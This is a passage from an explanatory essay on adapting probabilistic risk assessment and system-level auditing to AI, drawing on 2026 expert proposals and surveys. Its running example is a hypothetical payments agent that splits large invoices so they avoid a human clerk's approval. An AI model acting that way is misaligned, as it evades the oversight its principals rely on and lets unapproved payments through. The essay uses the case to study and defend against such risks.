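Probabilistic risk assessment quantifies risk. Its first large-scale use was a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety, according to Jackson and colleagues. Analysts use two kinds of diagram: fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and event trees, which work forwards from an initial problem through the safeguards, each of which either works or fails.

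Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company receives 200 large invoices a year. The agent gets the amount wrong on 2% of them, and the clerk catches 90% of these errors. The expected number of wrong payments a year is

200 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.4

Now suppose that the agent also splits a quarter of the large invoices, whether or not the amount is right. The clerk never sees those, so all their errors get through:

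200 × 0.02 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 1.3

An analyst who left out the possibility of splitting would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than three, even if every other number was correct.

Probabilistic risk assessment is difficult to use for AI mainly because analysts have to know in advance how a system can fail. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that engineers can divide a power network into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates. Nobody can divide a modern AI model this way. The model may also develop new ways to fail, so they compare the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

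Their adapted method makes three main changes:

- Assessors start with the features of the AI system instead of a list of known failures. They consider its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect.
- They trace the paths from these features to harm in both directions.
- They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

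For the payments agent, the assessors would note that it can find ways round obstacles and has access to the bank. They would work backwards from an unapproved payment, looking for ways a large invoice could avoid the clerk. They might be able to say only that the agent would split between 10% and 100% of large invoices, which gives between 0.76 and 4 wrong payments a year. Even this wide range would be enough to justify changing the clerk's limit if the change costs almost nothing.

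Another option is a Bayesian network, a diagram that records how the probability of each event depends on other events. In this example it would show that the clerk normally misses 10% of errors but misses all of them when the agent splits an invoice. Analysts can update it as new evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues warn that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to supply reliable numbers for them.

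There is little evidence yet about how well any of these methods finds hazards in AI systems. Supporters of STPA report that it has revealed problems in aircraft and power plants that older methods missed, but most components in those industries behave far more predictably than an AI agent. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, list validating AI risk models as an open problem in the field. Casper and Mindermann note that structured techniques common in nuclear safety and flight control are not yet widely used for AI.

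Researchers could use the incidents of 2026 to compare the methods fairly. They could give analysts a description of each test as its organisers understood it beforehand, without the outcome, and count how many of the real problems each method found. They would also need to count false alarms, because a method that identified the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests along with 500 harmless possibilities would not have helped much.

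### What expert bodies proposed in 2026

The main expert proposals of 2026 would add system-level assessment to model testing without replacing it. The Federation of American Scientists recommends building up government expertise as a foundation for five pillars:

1. Better testing and early warning of dangerous capabilities
2. Controls on models and the computing power behind them
3. Rules for how organisations use AI
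4. Faster development of defensive uses than offensive ones
5. Resilience for when prevention fails

Its position is close to O'Keefe's. It accepts that safety depends partly on how people use a model, but argues that controls on models are essential because they can stop a dangerous capability before it spreads and becomes harder to contain.

The pillar on use is the most relevant to whole systems. Routine office tools would face few requirements, while systems that influence military strikes or biological design would need independent evaluation, continuous monitoring, detailed records and tested fallback procedures. Assessors would also check whether the people who approve an AI system's outputs have enough time, information, authority and training to reject them. They could then detect overloaded reviewers, which they could not do by testing only the model. The federation also wants organisations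 to avoid adding AI to complex, tightly coupled workflows without strong justification.

Casper and Mindermann propose assessing whether a critical system keeps working when a person makes a mistake, an insider attacks it or a component fails. They report that such audits are uncommon in AI. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, which suggests that better methods will achieve little unless companies have reasons to use them.

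In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper that sets out an agenda for AI in critical infrastructure, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is becoming essential to power grids, transport and communications, while AI itself needs electricity, water and telecommunications. Separate tests of the grid and the AI system could miss this mutual dependence. Suppose grid operators need AI software to restore power after a blackout, and the data centre running it has backup fuel for two days. If repairs take three days, the software will stop before the power returns.

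Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards in place before such connections become too expensive to change. They compare the situation to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which has exposed them to cyber threats ever since. The comparison is a good reason to act early, but it doesn't show how often AI will cause infrastructure to fail.

### Ranking 24 separate risks

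Even people who favour system-level assessment often sort risks by domain. The Federation of American Scientists groups its worst cases under headings such as biology, nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. Casper and Mindermann's summary for policymakers has separate entries for cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, and child safety, among others.

A large survey shows why it is hard to stop assessing AI risks one by one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks separately. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. It counted outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic.

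If organisations and governments added no new AI safeguards, the experts on average saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from 18 of the 24 risks. With practical safeguards, five risks still had a chance above 10%:

- dangerous capabilities
- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- the centralisation of power

These figures express the experts' beliefs and are not measured frequencies. Combining them into an overall risk also requires knowing how the risks are related. Suppose that 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85%. If they all describe the same catastrophe, the chance is 10%.

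The categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Competition between developers or states, another of the highest-rated risks, does much of its harm by making other risks in the same ranking worse, for instance by hurrying the release of an unsafe model.

Asking about every combination of risks would be difficult, because 24 risks form 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three, far too many for a panel to consider carefully. Asking about each risk separately at least produces usable answers. Future surveys could keep the separate questions and add some about a few combinations that specialists have reason to worry about, such as a cyberattack during a power failure.

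### Vagueness and blame

A common objection to system-level assessment is that it is too vague to act on. If a model fails a test, its developer knows what to repair, but if "the system" is found unsafe, it may not be clear who should fix what. System-level assessment also gives companies an excuse, because a developer can blame the customer for building a bad workflow while the customer blames the model.

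Narayanan and Kapoor recognise part of this problem. They think the belief that safety is a model property has lasted because it would be convenient if true. Developers would then be liable only when their safety guarantees failed. Without that belief, they admit, responsibility for misuse becomes "extremely messy". They suggest first requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, though they don't think this would be enough.

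A requirement for a whole workflow can be as definite as one for a model, though the objection is right about loosely worded duties. The company could put 100 faulty invoices through a test version of its accounts department, with the real agent and clerk, and require the workflow to stop at least 95 of them. An auditor could repeat the test after every major change. If the workflow failed, the records would show where the invoices got through.

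Regulators can also place duties on developers and users at the same time. Aviation authorities approve engines, aircraft and airlines, and an airline's obligations don't relieve the engine maker of its own. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that somebody must still check how the parts work together, a job the Federal Aviation Administration had largely left to Boeing.

For AI, the duties could follow what each organisation is able to find out:

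| Organisation | What it is well placed to examine |
|---|---|
| Developer | Dangerous capabilities, and how the model behaves when it can't complete a task |
| Company using the model | The whole workflow, the agent's access and the reviewers' workload |
| Regulator | Models and suppliers that many companies share |

Cost is a more serious obstacle than vagueness. Suppose a full test of a model costs $5 million and 100,000 companies use the model. The test then costs $50 per company. If each company has one workflow and testing it costs $20,000, testing them all would cost $2 billion, but testing the riskiest 1% would cost only $20 million. This is a strong argument for the federation's proposal to match requirements to the level of risk, although somebody would first have to identify the riskiest workflows.

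Duties at both levels also work only if information passes between them. A developer can't be expected to know that one bank rejects long reference numbers, and the bank's customers can't test for a weakness that the developer has kept secret. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a national system for reporting AI incidents, including near misses. If one company reported that its agent had split invoices to get them approved, other companies using the same agent could check their own approval limits before losing any money.
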